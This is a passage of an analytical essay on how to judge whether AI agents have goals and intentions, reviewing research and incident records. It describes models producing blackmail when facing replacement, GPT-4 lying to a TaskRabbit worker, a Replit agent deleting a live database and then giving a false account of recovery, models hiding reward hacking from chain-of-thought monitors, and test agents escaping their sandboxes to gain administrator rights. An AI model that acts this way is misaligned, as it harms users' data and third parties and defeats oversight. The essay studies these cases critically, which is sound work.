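| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese will choose right in the top and bottom rows and left in the other two, once it has had enough trials to learn about each change. A clockwork mouse that always turns right does just as well as the real one in the top row, so watching them there, however long, wouldn't distinguish them.

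The method can also distinguish an end from a means. Suppose the experimenters give the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. Changes to the ice should then still affect its choice if it wanted to be in the right-hand square for its own sake, but not if it only wanted cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool. The designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The frozen policy left after training generally isn't an agent, but the training process is, because training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy.

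This verdict is less obvious for a language model. Suppose an administrator changes the laptop in the disk-space example so that `rm` moves files to a recycling folder on the same disk. Deleting the cache then frees no space. If the harness returned a new reading of the free space, the model would probably output a command to empty the recycling folder. The weights haven't changed, so in one sense the policy is the same and has only received different text, but in another sense the run has adapted to a change in what its commands do.

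There is a good case for counting adaptation within a run. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to inform people of a change in the consequences of their actions, because one can tell them. One can also tell a language model in text, whereas the mouse has to learn of the change through repeated trials. We also don't require a person's genes to change before we say they have adapted.

However, a thermostat also responds to new readings without adapting in the relevant sense. A run might be doing the same in a more elaborate way, giving a response to "disk still full" that the model learned from thousands of similar transcripts. Researchers could check by changing the consequences in a way that no training text is likely to describe, for instance by making `rm` free space only for files with an odd number of letters in their names. If later commands suited the new rule, it would be reasonable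 to treat the weights and the accumulated text together as the thing that adapts. The definition allows this, because Kenton and colleagues hold that what counts as a decision depends on which variables one includes.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score, whereas the adaptation test gives a yes or no answer. A decision is more goal-directed towards an outcome the better we can predict it by assuming that it optimises that outcome. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best goal-based prediction gives to each choice, minus the same average for random guessing. To allow for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly, the prediction can assume any level of success, but it must otherwise treat behaviour as random as possible.

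A mouse that can see where the cheese is might go towards it 80 percent of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing between two directions gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese determines its behaviour as completely.

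MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on a simulated traveller crossing a grid beside a cliff. As they enlarged the target area from one square to four, even a perfect traveller scored lower. Many routes lead to an easy goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

For language models, the choice of which outcome to score matters a great deal. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly that, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on its output text would be of little use. In the disk-space run, it would be better to measure free space or the files that remain. Even then, the score can't always separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least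 as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. The commands affect free space only through which files exist, so the run would score at least as high for having certain files gone as for freeing space.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The mouse's run through the maze fits a desire for this piece of cheese, for any cheese, or for an end to its hunger. They also imagine a mouse near a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes, so that random wandering looks like perfect pursuit of the black hole. The measure gives zero for outcomes that a system can't affect, which seems to solve the black hole example, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on how one models the system's choices.

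The problem of fine distinctions is more serious, because "freeing space", "satisfying the user" and "producing what earned high scores in training" all fit the disk-space run. Some attributions are still better than others, even though a score depends on the chosen outcome. A tester can offer the mouse other food, or have the user ask for something that would fill the disk. Each such change rules out some descriptions, though never all of them.

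Researchers can also look inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with *probes*, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal numbers, partly because a system directed at a goal may still lack the ability to achieve it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that models given a programming task, such as sorting a list, internally encode upcoming steps such as "merge the two halves". The researchers could read out a description of the next step in words and use the encoding to trigger the same step in a different programming language. This is better evidence of a goal than a successful program would be, since one representation can lead to different text, but the goal came from the prompt.

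### Whose objective it is

A model usually receives its task in its input, unlike a mouse in a maze, which is driven by its own hunger. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that deceptive behaviour can't by itself show that a deceptive objective belongs to the model. He gives the example of a program that uses two coin flips to write a statement. The first decides between "I will trade on insider information" and "I will not", and the second decides whether the statement says "I will" or "I will not" "admit this to the user". A quarter of the statements describe trading and hiding it, though nothing in the program chose either to mislead anyone. To show real deception, researchers need evidence that the model favoured a false answer before sampling, and did so because of the answer's effect on the recipient. Even then, the objective may have come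 from the prompt or from patterns in the training text.

Shkolnikov tested these steps on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In a story about a trading system that has used an inside tip, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher if the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. So the chance to mislead someone influenced both models, but the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the questions were framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when they were framed negatively.

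The evidence that the models pursued a goal was weaker. Giving the trading system the objective of maximising returns increased concealment when hiding the tip preserved the gains and, by a smaller amount, when hiding it lost them. If the system were pursuing returns, the objective should have reduced concealment in the second case. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks did not adequately establish that the models had registered the payoffs. Telling the model to hide the tip added about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, much more than supplying an objective and a reason to hide it.

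Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows that a deceptive objective is the model's own, because training and input already explain the output, and applies the same reasoning to the July intrusion at Hugging Face. This is a sound warning about evidence, though it is based on one researcher's preprint and two fairly small models, but it is too strict as a condition for having goals. Upbringing, genes and circumstances may fully explain a person's ambitions too, and we don't conclude that the person has none. Similarly, the removal worker in the earlier example was still acting, even though the task came from someone else.

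It would be more useful to ask where a goal is stored and what would remove it. Editing the prompt can remove a goal that exists only there, but a goal trained into the weights remains when the weights are copied, so it can reasonably be said to belong to the model. Even systems built to choose their own goals may have only goals that come from the prompt. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that such a system is still constrained by its implementation or its standing instructions, even ones as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

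Suppose a model often outputs a blackmail threat when a company is about to replace it. The cause may be a goal in the prompt, a goal of staying in use that the model acquired in training, or the story's resemblance to others in which someone resorts to blackmail. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of outputs across situations, so an experiment could separate them by keeping the weights fixed and changing the situation.

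| Change to the situation | The goal is in the prompt | The goal is in the weights | The story invites blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the stated goal but keep the planned replacement | Threats stop | Threats continue | Threats continue |
| Say that the new model will pursue the same goal | Threats stop | Threats continue | Threats continue |
| Say that blackmail can't prevent the replacement | Threats stop | Threats stop | Threats continue |
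| Keep the incentives but tell an unrelated, undramatic story | Harmful steps continue | Harmful steps continue | Harmful steps stop |

Real results would be rates, and several explanations could each be partly right. To check that the method works, researchers could first train one copy of a model to pursue a known goal and see whether the expected pattern appears. They could then compare versions of the model from before and after each training stage to help show where a goal came from. Removing the harness is a poorer test. If a run stops pursuing a task without the harness, Shkolnikov attributes the persistence to the harness. If the text continues, this shows little, because a model keeps producing tokens until it outputs a stop marker.

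### The agentic misalignment study

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment", published in June 2025. It tested models including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 Beta. Each model played an AI assistant working for a fictional company. In the blackmail scenario, the assistant, called Alex, had a goal to pursue for the company and access to emails showing that an employee who might stand in its way was having an affair. Other scenarios tested for espionage and sabotage. Anthropic reported that models from every developer turned to "malicious insider behaviors" in at least some cases when there was no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

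The rate of blackmail depends strongly on the prompt. In a simplified version of Anthropic's test, *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 produced blackmail in 65 percent of cases. Assigning the model the role of "principal" in its standing instructions reduced this to 11 percent. In a version where the compromising secret was bribery instead of an affair, a combined role of principal and mother reduced the rate from 36 to 8 percent. That changing only the role had such a large effect counts against a fixed goal of self-preservation, but it doesn't rule out a weaker tendency that a suitable role suppresses.

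In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) criticise this study and others on "scheming", the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. In one famous anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Excitement about the ape research faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

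Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerated language. They write that Anthropic acknowledges, in the supplementary material to its blackmail study, that the scenario ruled out other ways of achieving the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The result shows that models can produce blackmail but gives little evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere. The critics also question the description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". A model could produce such actions by playing a role, which wouldn't show that it wants to hurt people.

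One suggested test is to compare a frightening story with a harmless one that contains an equal conflict. If a model also wavers when it is instructed to recommend one dessert but told that another is better, its wavering between finishing a task and shutting down may only reflect conflicting instructions.

In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, Costa (2026) draws on Friedrich Nietzsche's view that grammar leads us to invent a doer behind every deed. She argues that "agentic" began as a name for software that calls a model repeatedly, and that researchers then claimed to find in their results the agency they had already assumed by using the name. One definition she quotes describes misalignment as a conflict with a model's "internal goals", so anyone who applies it has already assumed that the model has some. In her view, the main danger is incoherent systems combined with human projections onto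 them, rather than an emerging agent.

Costa is right that the vocabulary can't serve as evidence of an agent, but grammar can't rule one out either, since "the mouse wants cheese" has the same form. To show that nothing in the machine corresponds to an agent, she would need evidence about the machine, and the work on encoded goals suggests that something does, at least to some extent. Anthropic's findings can also be reported in her terms, as the share of runs that produced a blackmail message. Described that way, they are still a problem for a company that connects such a system to its email.

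Defenders of the study can give Summerfield and colleagues a similar reply. A stress test is supposed to be extreme, and finding a failure is useful even if the failure is rare in normal use. There is also evidence from less contrived settings. Earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview searched for login details while working on users' tasks, without a scenario that ruled out every other option. This partly answers the charge that harmful behaviour appears only in scripted scenarios. It doesn't show that the models had goals of their own, since Anthropic interpreted most of those steps as attempts to finish the task.

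A small replication found no blackmail. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran a blackmail scenario and an espionage scenario on four models with two prompting methods, three times each, for 48 outputs. The models clearly refused in the espionage scenario. In the blackmail scenario, some outputs were cut off at the length limit, but the models were refusing up to that point. If the true blackmail rate were 10 percent, 24 blackmail runs would still show none about 8 percent of the time. Anthropic's scenarios had also been public for months, so the models may have learned to refuse that particular story. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public scenarios.

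### When belief and action differ

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a model's actions are determined by something like beliefs and goals together. In the study, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, had to navigate a 9 × 9 grid, picking up a key to open a door on the way to a goal square. At each of 3,194 steps, the model saw the whole grid, wrote a chain of thought and chose one of four moves. The researchers used probes to estimate what the model represented about its position, the key and the door, and inferred from its moves how much value it placed on each position.

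The *belief–action gap* is the expected value of the best move minus the expected value of the move the model made, both calculated from the decoded belief. Suppose the probes give a 70 percent chance that the model represents itself as being at A and a 30 percent chance that it represents itself as being at B. If going up is worth 10 from A and 0 from B, its expected value is 7. If going left is worth 4 from A and 6 from B, its expected value is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6. If the model goes left, the gap is 7 − 4.6 = 2.4.

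The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any chain of thought, and 0.268 after the chain of thought. The moves then fitted the decoded beliefs better, although the beliefs had become less precise. The probes' accuracy in locating the model fell from 34.8 to 13.1 percent for positions they hadn't seen in training.

The gap doesn't involve anything the model said about its position. The researchers asked about that separately, and in three failures that they describe as illustrations, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a certain direction but had moved in that direction anyway. Someone who saw only the answers would have predicted a different move.

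These estimates are rough. The inferred values predicted only 29.2 percent of moves before the chain of thought and 45.2 percent after it, while random guessing would get 25 percent. Part of the reduction in the gap could therefore come from a better estimate of the values. Okcu and colleagues also stress that a probe shows what can be decoded from a model, not what the model uses. Their results still weaken the common inference that a harmful step must come from a wrong belief or a bad goal, since it may also occur when the model's beliefs and goals do not support it.

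### Chain of thought as evidence of intention

A model's chain of thought is worth reading because it may include references to a rule, a plan or an obstacle that the commands alone don't reveal. Incident reports often quote it as if it were a diary, but a sentence such as "I need to hide this" may not describe an intention that already existed.

In one line of experiments that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. Models often switched to the hinted answer, but their chains of thought mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 percent of those cases. Some people interpreted the omissions as attempts to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues object that the figure has no baseline, because nobody knows how often a chain of thought should mention an influence.

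A model can also report a choice it never made. Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so nothing could have made the secret choice vary between runs. Yet when asked later, the models named options spread across all ten. When the input did contain a secret choice, they gave it about 99.9 percent of the probability. The models could therefore retain a choice that existed, but a confident answer about an earlier choice didn't show that they had made one.

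Okcu and colleagues tested when the model settled on a move by stopping its chain of thought at many points and forcing it to choose. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions where the text also announced a choice, with a sentence like "so I should go left", the preference had nearly always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens.

The chain of thought still influenced the model's moves. When the researchers gave the model one grid with the start of a chain of thought written for another, it gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with that chain of thought, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the grid it was shown. The researchers also added a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move if it had given a probability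 below 0.7 to the move it eventually made without the sentence, and it switched in 62.5 percent of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases.

Suppose a model's chain of thought contains "This is unauthorised" and the model then issues the command anyway. We know that the sentence was a likely continuation of a text that probably included the rule. If a person had written it, we would read it as a confession, assuming that they knew the rule, understood that it applied and chose to break it. Once sampled, the sentence becomes part of the input for every later step. It might make a refusal more likely, since in many texts people obey a prohibition after mentioning it. It might also make concealment more likely, since in many stories a character who says such a thing then hides what happened.

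When a sentence in a model's output looks like proof of guilt, investigators can test whether it made the violation more or less likely by running the model many times from that point, with the sentence in place and with a neutral one instead. Suppose the model breaks the rule in 30 of 100 runs with the original sentence and 60 of 100 with the neutral one. The sentence would then have halved the rate of violations, and the run under investigation would be one of those in which the model broke the rule anyway. If the numbers were reversed, the sentence would have contributed to the violation, but that wouldn't prove that the model already intended to break the rule.

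For someone monitoring a live system, it matters less whether a sentence expresses an intention. A sentence in which the model says its next step is unauthorised is a good reason to stop the run and check either way. But the absence of such a sentence is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Summerfield and colleagues also cite work in which researchers monitored the chain of thought during training to prevent reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The models learned to leave out the sentences that revealed reward hacking.

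## Earlier incidents and what the first reports got wrong

Most people who hear about an AI incident never see the chain of thought or the commands. They read a headline or a retelling in which someone else has chosen what to leave out. Three incidents, from 2023, 2025 and 2026, became famous in versions that the records contradict, although something surprising did happen in each.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

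In autumn 2024, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told a story about GPT-4, a model OpenAI had released in March 2023, on the American talk show *Morning Joe*. In his telling, OpenAI tested the model on CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. GPT-4 couldn't solve them, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker for help. The worker asked if it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker believed it and solved the puzzle.

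According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, Harari's version is nearly identical to the one in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which leaves out the researchers' prompts and interventions. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around CAPTCHA* (2023) reproduced OpenAI's list of steps, which starts with GPT-4 messaging the worker. Cox's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* quoted the last line, "The human then provides the results."

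The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran the test, and its evaluators later published a transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*. They were studying whether models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls this "autonomous replication and adaptation". The table separates what the people did in the transcript from what the model did.

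| Stage | What people did | What the model generated |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Researchers told the model to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves CAPTCHAs. They supplied a TaskRabbit login, the false name Mary Brown, an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250. | A plan for the job posting |
| Hiring | A researcher did the typing and clicking and gave the model each page as text. The worker opened the account. | Browser commands, a job description, an offer of $20, the choice of worker and the chat messages |
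| A CAPTCHA on 2Captcha's login page | A researcher deleted the model's next step and wrote in its place that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. | First a proposal to delegate the puzzle to another instance of itself, then, after the replacement, a request to the worker |
| The worker asks about a robot | The transcript shows no intervention. | A note that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse, then a denial and the claim of a vision impairment |
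| Afterwards | The worker solved a second puzzle. The researcher ended the run when the solution turned out to have expired. | A five-star review, a 10 percent tip and a return to the login page |

In the transcript, the worker had already opened the account and solved one puzzle before asking the question that prompted the lie, whereas in the popular version the lie is what gets the worker to help. The worker did provide a second solution after the lie, but it was useless, plausibly because a person at the browser was too slow. The researcher's replacement step had sent the run back to the worker. Without that step, the run would have continued from the idea of delegating to another instance, and nobody knows where that would have led.

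ARC Evals helped the model when it got stuck on something that seemed trivial, because the evaluators wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of models at the time. In their later work, they gave no help and intervened only when a model refused a task. Helping is legitimate in an exploratory test, but a summary that omits the help makes it look as if the model carried out the whole sequence alone. A summary in the AI Incident Database's *TaskRabbit worker* also omits it, describing GPT-4 as contacting the worker and posing as a visually impaired person without mentioning the researcher at the browser.

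The false denial is still surprising. The published part of the prompt contained no instruction to deny being a robot or to mention eyesight. But it is hard to call the lie entirely unprompted, because the evaluators withheld the exact wording of their general instructions and had supplied a false human name, which a truthful answer would have contradicted. Quanta Magazine attributes the excuse to the many online accounts of blind and partially sighted people struggling with CAPTCHAs, which would make it a likely continuation. That may well be why the model produced this excuse and not another, but the worker still received a false answer to a sincere question.

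Quanta Magazine amended its essay in April 2026 because it had misdescribed how people guided the model. The amended version still contains errors. It attributes the evaluators' work to OpenAI's researchers, and it describes the model as forgetting what it was doing, although the transcript contains a proposal to solve the puzzle another way.

An accurate short account might read: "Researchers told GPT-4 to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, gave it an account under a false name, operated the browser for it and rewrote one of its steps. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model generated a denial and an excuse that do not appear in its published instructions."

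### The Grok "apology"

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, generated a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request and posted it publicly. In early January Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, and CNBC reported that Grok was fixing "lapses" in its safeguards. The Guardian, in a subheading, attributed the repairs to xAI.

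xAI had said nothing of the kind. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, traces the mistake to the news agency Reuters. Its reporters had asked xAI for comment and received the company's stock reply, "legacy media lies". They also found a post on Grok's account, addressed to "Dear Community", that expressed deep regret, called the image "a failure in safeguards" and stated that xAI was reviewing the matter. Reuters put this "statement" in its headline and story, and other outlets adapted the story before Reuters amended it.

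The reports had left out an earlier post in the same thread, in which a user told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened" (quoted in Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*, 2026). Someone also asked Grok for a "defiant non-apology", and it generated a post that dismissed the image as "just pixels" and told critics to log off. *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* points out that the apology and the non-apology appeared within 24 hours of each other, and that neither should count as an official statement. Together they work as a small experiment, because the subject stayed the same while the tone changed with the request.

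CNBC's report of urgent repairs came from a third post, Grok's reply to a user who had been raising the problem for days. Futurism's *Buck Stopper* quotes the line "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". This post was easier to mistake for a company statement because "we" seems to refer to xAI's staff. But a model trained on text that includes many customer-service replies would be likely to produce "we" whether or not anyone was fixing anything.

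Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported on 2 January that the apology came from a user's request, though the same article said that Grok had "admitted" generating the images. The next day X's safety team published its first official response, which blamed the users who had prompted Grok and did not apologise for it, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Readers of the earlier headlines would have thought the company had accepted fault.

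Reporters had some excuse for the confusion, because xAI did publish a real apology after Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, described it as a series of posts in which Grok apologised but which appeared to be an official statement from xAI. NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes the company as saying that it had investigated and traced the problem to an update in software separate from the language model. Neither the name on a post nor its apologetic tone shows whether it is a company statement, so readers have to check what the post is replying to and whether the company stands behind it.

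### What an apology requires

Parker Molloy argues in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* that Grok cannot apologise because it is not a sentient entity capable of speech acts, blame or remorse. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as promising, naming or apologising. Molloy is right about the January post, but lack of sentience can't be the whole reason, because xAI apologised in July and companies have no feelings either.

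In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways in which a speech act can fail. It can be insincere, or it can fail to take place because the speaker lacks the authority to perform it. Someone who offers congratulations without feeling pleased has still congratulated the other person. But someone who smashes a bottle against a new ship and announces a name has not named the ship unless the owners appointed that person to do so.

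An apology needs more than suitable words. It concerns something the speaker, or someone the speaker represents, did. The speaker accepts that it was wrong, takes responsibility for it and expresses regret. Usually the speaker also promises to make amends or not to do it again, so other people can complain if nothing changes.

The January post was worded like a proper apology, but nobody at xAI had authorised Grok to accept fault for the company or to announce a review. The post also could not commit Grok to anything, because writing it changed neither the model's weights nor its standing instructions, and the next user could ask for the opposite. Producing both the apology and the defiant post therefore broke no commitment, although a person who published both would be going back on their word.

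If a press officer had asked Grok for a draft, approved the same text and published it for xAI, the company would have apologised, and reporters could have asked it what the review had found. The difference is that xAI would have adopted the words and could have answered for them, whether or not a model can feel regret.

Molloy calls such headlines a gift to technology companies that don't want to answer for their products. A better report would have said that xAI sent only an automatic reply to questions about the image, and that Grok generated an apology when a user asked for one and a defiant refusal when asked for that. It would still have included the most surprising fact, that newsrooms with specialist technology reporters mistook generated text for a corporate statement.

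### The Replit agent and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-English instructions. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* described the agent as having gone rogue, "panicked" and tried to cover up what it had done. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) added that Replit had no way to restore the project and that everything was lost.

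Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data (the data a live app uses) and called this unacceptable. But the popular version of the story leaves out how the software was set up. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the app used the same database for development and for live data, which Lemkin's side had not realised, and the agent had direct access to it. Lemkin had declared a "code freeze" and repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters. Replit's software could not enforce a freeze, so the freeze existed only as text in the model's input.

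Lemkin then questioned the agent, and many reports relied on its answers. The table compares its output with what he and Replit established.

| What the agent's output claimed | What Lemkin and Replit established |
|---|---|
| Something had happened since the last login that cleared the data | The agent had deleted the data |
| It had broken an instruction to make no changes without permission | Correct, although only the text of the instruction stood in its way |
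| Rollback (returning to a saved version) was impossible, because it had destroyed every version | Rollback worked, and the data came back |
| It had "panicked instead of thinking" | No evidence apart from the output itself |

The most damaging error was the claim that a rollback could not restore the database. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* found that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollback as reversing database changes. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollback, and that its false answer nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin posted on 19 July that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work" (quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). Reports differ on who restored the data. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software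 company's database*, credits Lemkin, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

The false claim still appeared after it had been corrected. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), refers to "permanent data loss". The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated.

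It also states that the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion. But The Register and Hackaday report that Lemkin was complaining about invented data before the database disappeared. He believed the agent had used that data to hide bugs, and he also accused it of trying to conceal the deletion. The first message, which said that something had happened, was certainly misleading. But the later claim that every copy was permanently gone is hard to explain as an attempt to hide the loss, and a model without the relevant documentation could easily have produced it by mistake.

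A corrected report could say that Replit had given its agent access to a live database, that the agent deleted the database despite repeated written instructions to change nothing, and that it then generated a false statement that the data could not be recovered. This should still alarm anyone who relies on written instructions, even in capital letters, to prevent such changes.

### A model's account of itself

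Courts and reporters value a witness because the witness perceived an event, remembers it and can answer further questions about it. An AI agent's explanation of an earlier step is based instead on the text of the run, as in the disk-space example. Unlike a chain of thought, the explanation comes after the step it describes, so it can't have influenced that step.

Some of these answers can still be useful, depending on what record the model could have drawn on. The claim that the agent broke an instruction could come straight from the conversation, which contained the instruction. To describe rollback correctly, the agent would have needed documentation it didn't have. A list of commands would contain no record of panic, but people often explain hasty mistakes by saying "I panicked", and such explanations are common in training text. A model may have some access to its own internal states,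 but a confident answer doesn't establish this, because Shkolnikov's models also named a "secret choice" when they had never made one.

The wording of the question also matters. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already included the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze, and the answer confirmed all three. Lemkin also had the agent write an apology email and score the severity of its actions, which it put at 95 out of 100. Journalists then quoted some of this output as an admission. Nolan, for instance, wrote that the agent "admitted" to panicking.

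A simple control is to ask a model about something that never happened. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes telling ChatGPT that a month earlier it had recommended hiring a giraffe as a company's chief executive. ChatGPT apologised, though it had never given this advice. If a model apologises equally well for real and invented offences, its apology is no evidence that the offence took place. Investigators could run a similar check on a real incident by giving several copies of the model the same log and asking each a different question, such as whether a backup program caused the loss. They should also repeat each question, because Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that identical prompts can produce different accounts of a model's capabilities.

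Lawyers have made the same mistake as reporters. Ball describes a complaint against Google in which the publishers Hachette and Cengage cite Gemini, Google's model, as having "confirmed" that its training data included N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. Developers don't normally give a trained model a list of its training texts to consult. Long, accurate quotations from the novel would be real evidence if Gemini hadn't looked them up. Gemini's output saying that it was trained on the book adds very little to that evidence.

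Lemkin drew a similar lesson, telling Nolan that in future he would challenge the agent's claims about what it had done to a database. In his case, the way to check was to try the rollback.

### What incident reports leave open

Even an accurate report of one incident is little evidence of how often such incidents happen. Nolan gives the number of lost records but not the number of Replit sessions in which nothing went wrong. If ten users of a product report a deleted database, the reported rate is one in a thousand if there were 10,000 sessions and one in a million if there were 10 million. Some users won't notice a loss or won't report it, so the true rate may be higher. Counting articles doesn't help, because one event can produce many of them. The AI Incident Database lists five reports for the Replit case.

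The incidents that become famous are unusual. Lemkin was posting daily updates about his project and had screenshots of the agent's most quotable lines. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, mentions a suspicion that the story was a little too shareable to be entirely real. Masad confirmed that the deletion happened, but newspapers would probably never have reported a less dramatic loss suffered by someone with no followers.

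A report also can't establish what the system would have done under different instructions. The evaluators published one run of the TaskRabbit test, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 would have lied without the false name, or how often it would have lied with it. Warnings may reduce deletions even though eleven of them failed in the Replit case. Suppose they cut the risk of a deletion from 2 percent of sessions to 0.5 percent. Over 100,000 sessions, they would prevent about 1,500 deletions, and the users whose data was saved would have nothing to report. About 500 users would still lose data, and each could truthfully report that the agent had ignored the warnings.

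Permissions are easier to reason about than instructions. Replit now gives each published app a separate production database, and according to Replit's *Development and production*, changes made during development don't directly modify live data. The same command run against a development database would have left Lemkin's live records unchanged, and we can see this without knowing how a model responds to instructions in capital letters.

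## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the words used for it

The intrusion into Hugging Face left a much larger record than the Replit deletion. It includes more than 70,000 messages and files that AI agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. OpenAI published an account of the intrusion on 26 August 2026. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported their findings from these records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

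### The test and the first message boards

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack software before it decides what safeguards they need. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, gave the models short, generic standing instructions, and didn't run its software for monitoring chains of thought.

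Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally and that had internet access.

The problems began during training, two months before the intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent on 8 May needed documents that it couldn't reach offline, and it left a file in Artifactory while trying to reach the internet. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them a shared login with write access. By 26 May, however, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around then.

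On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and to messages in Artifactory, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

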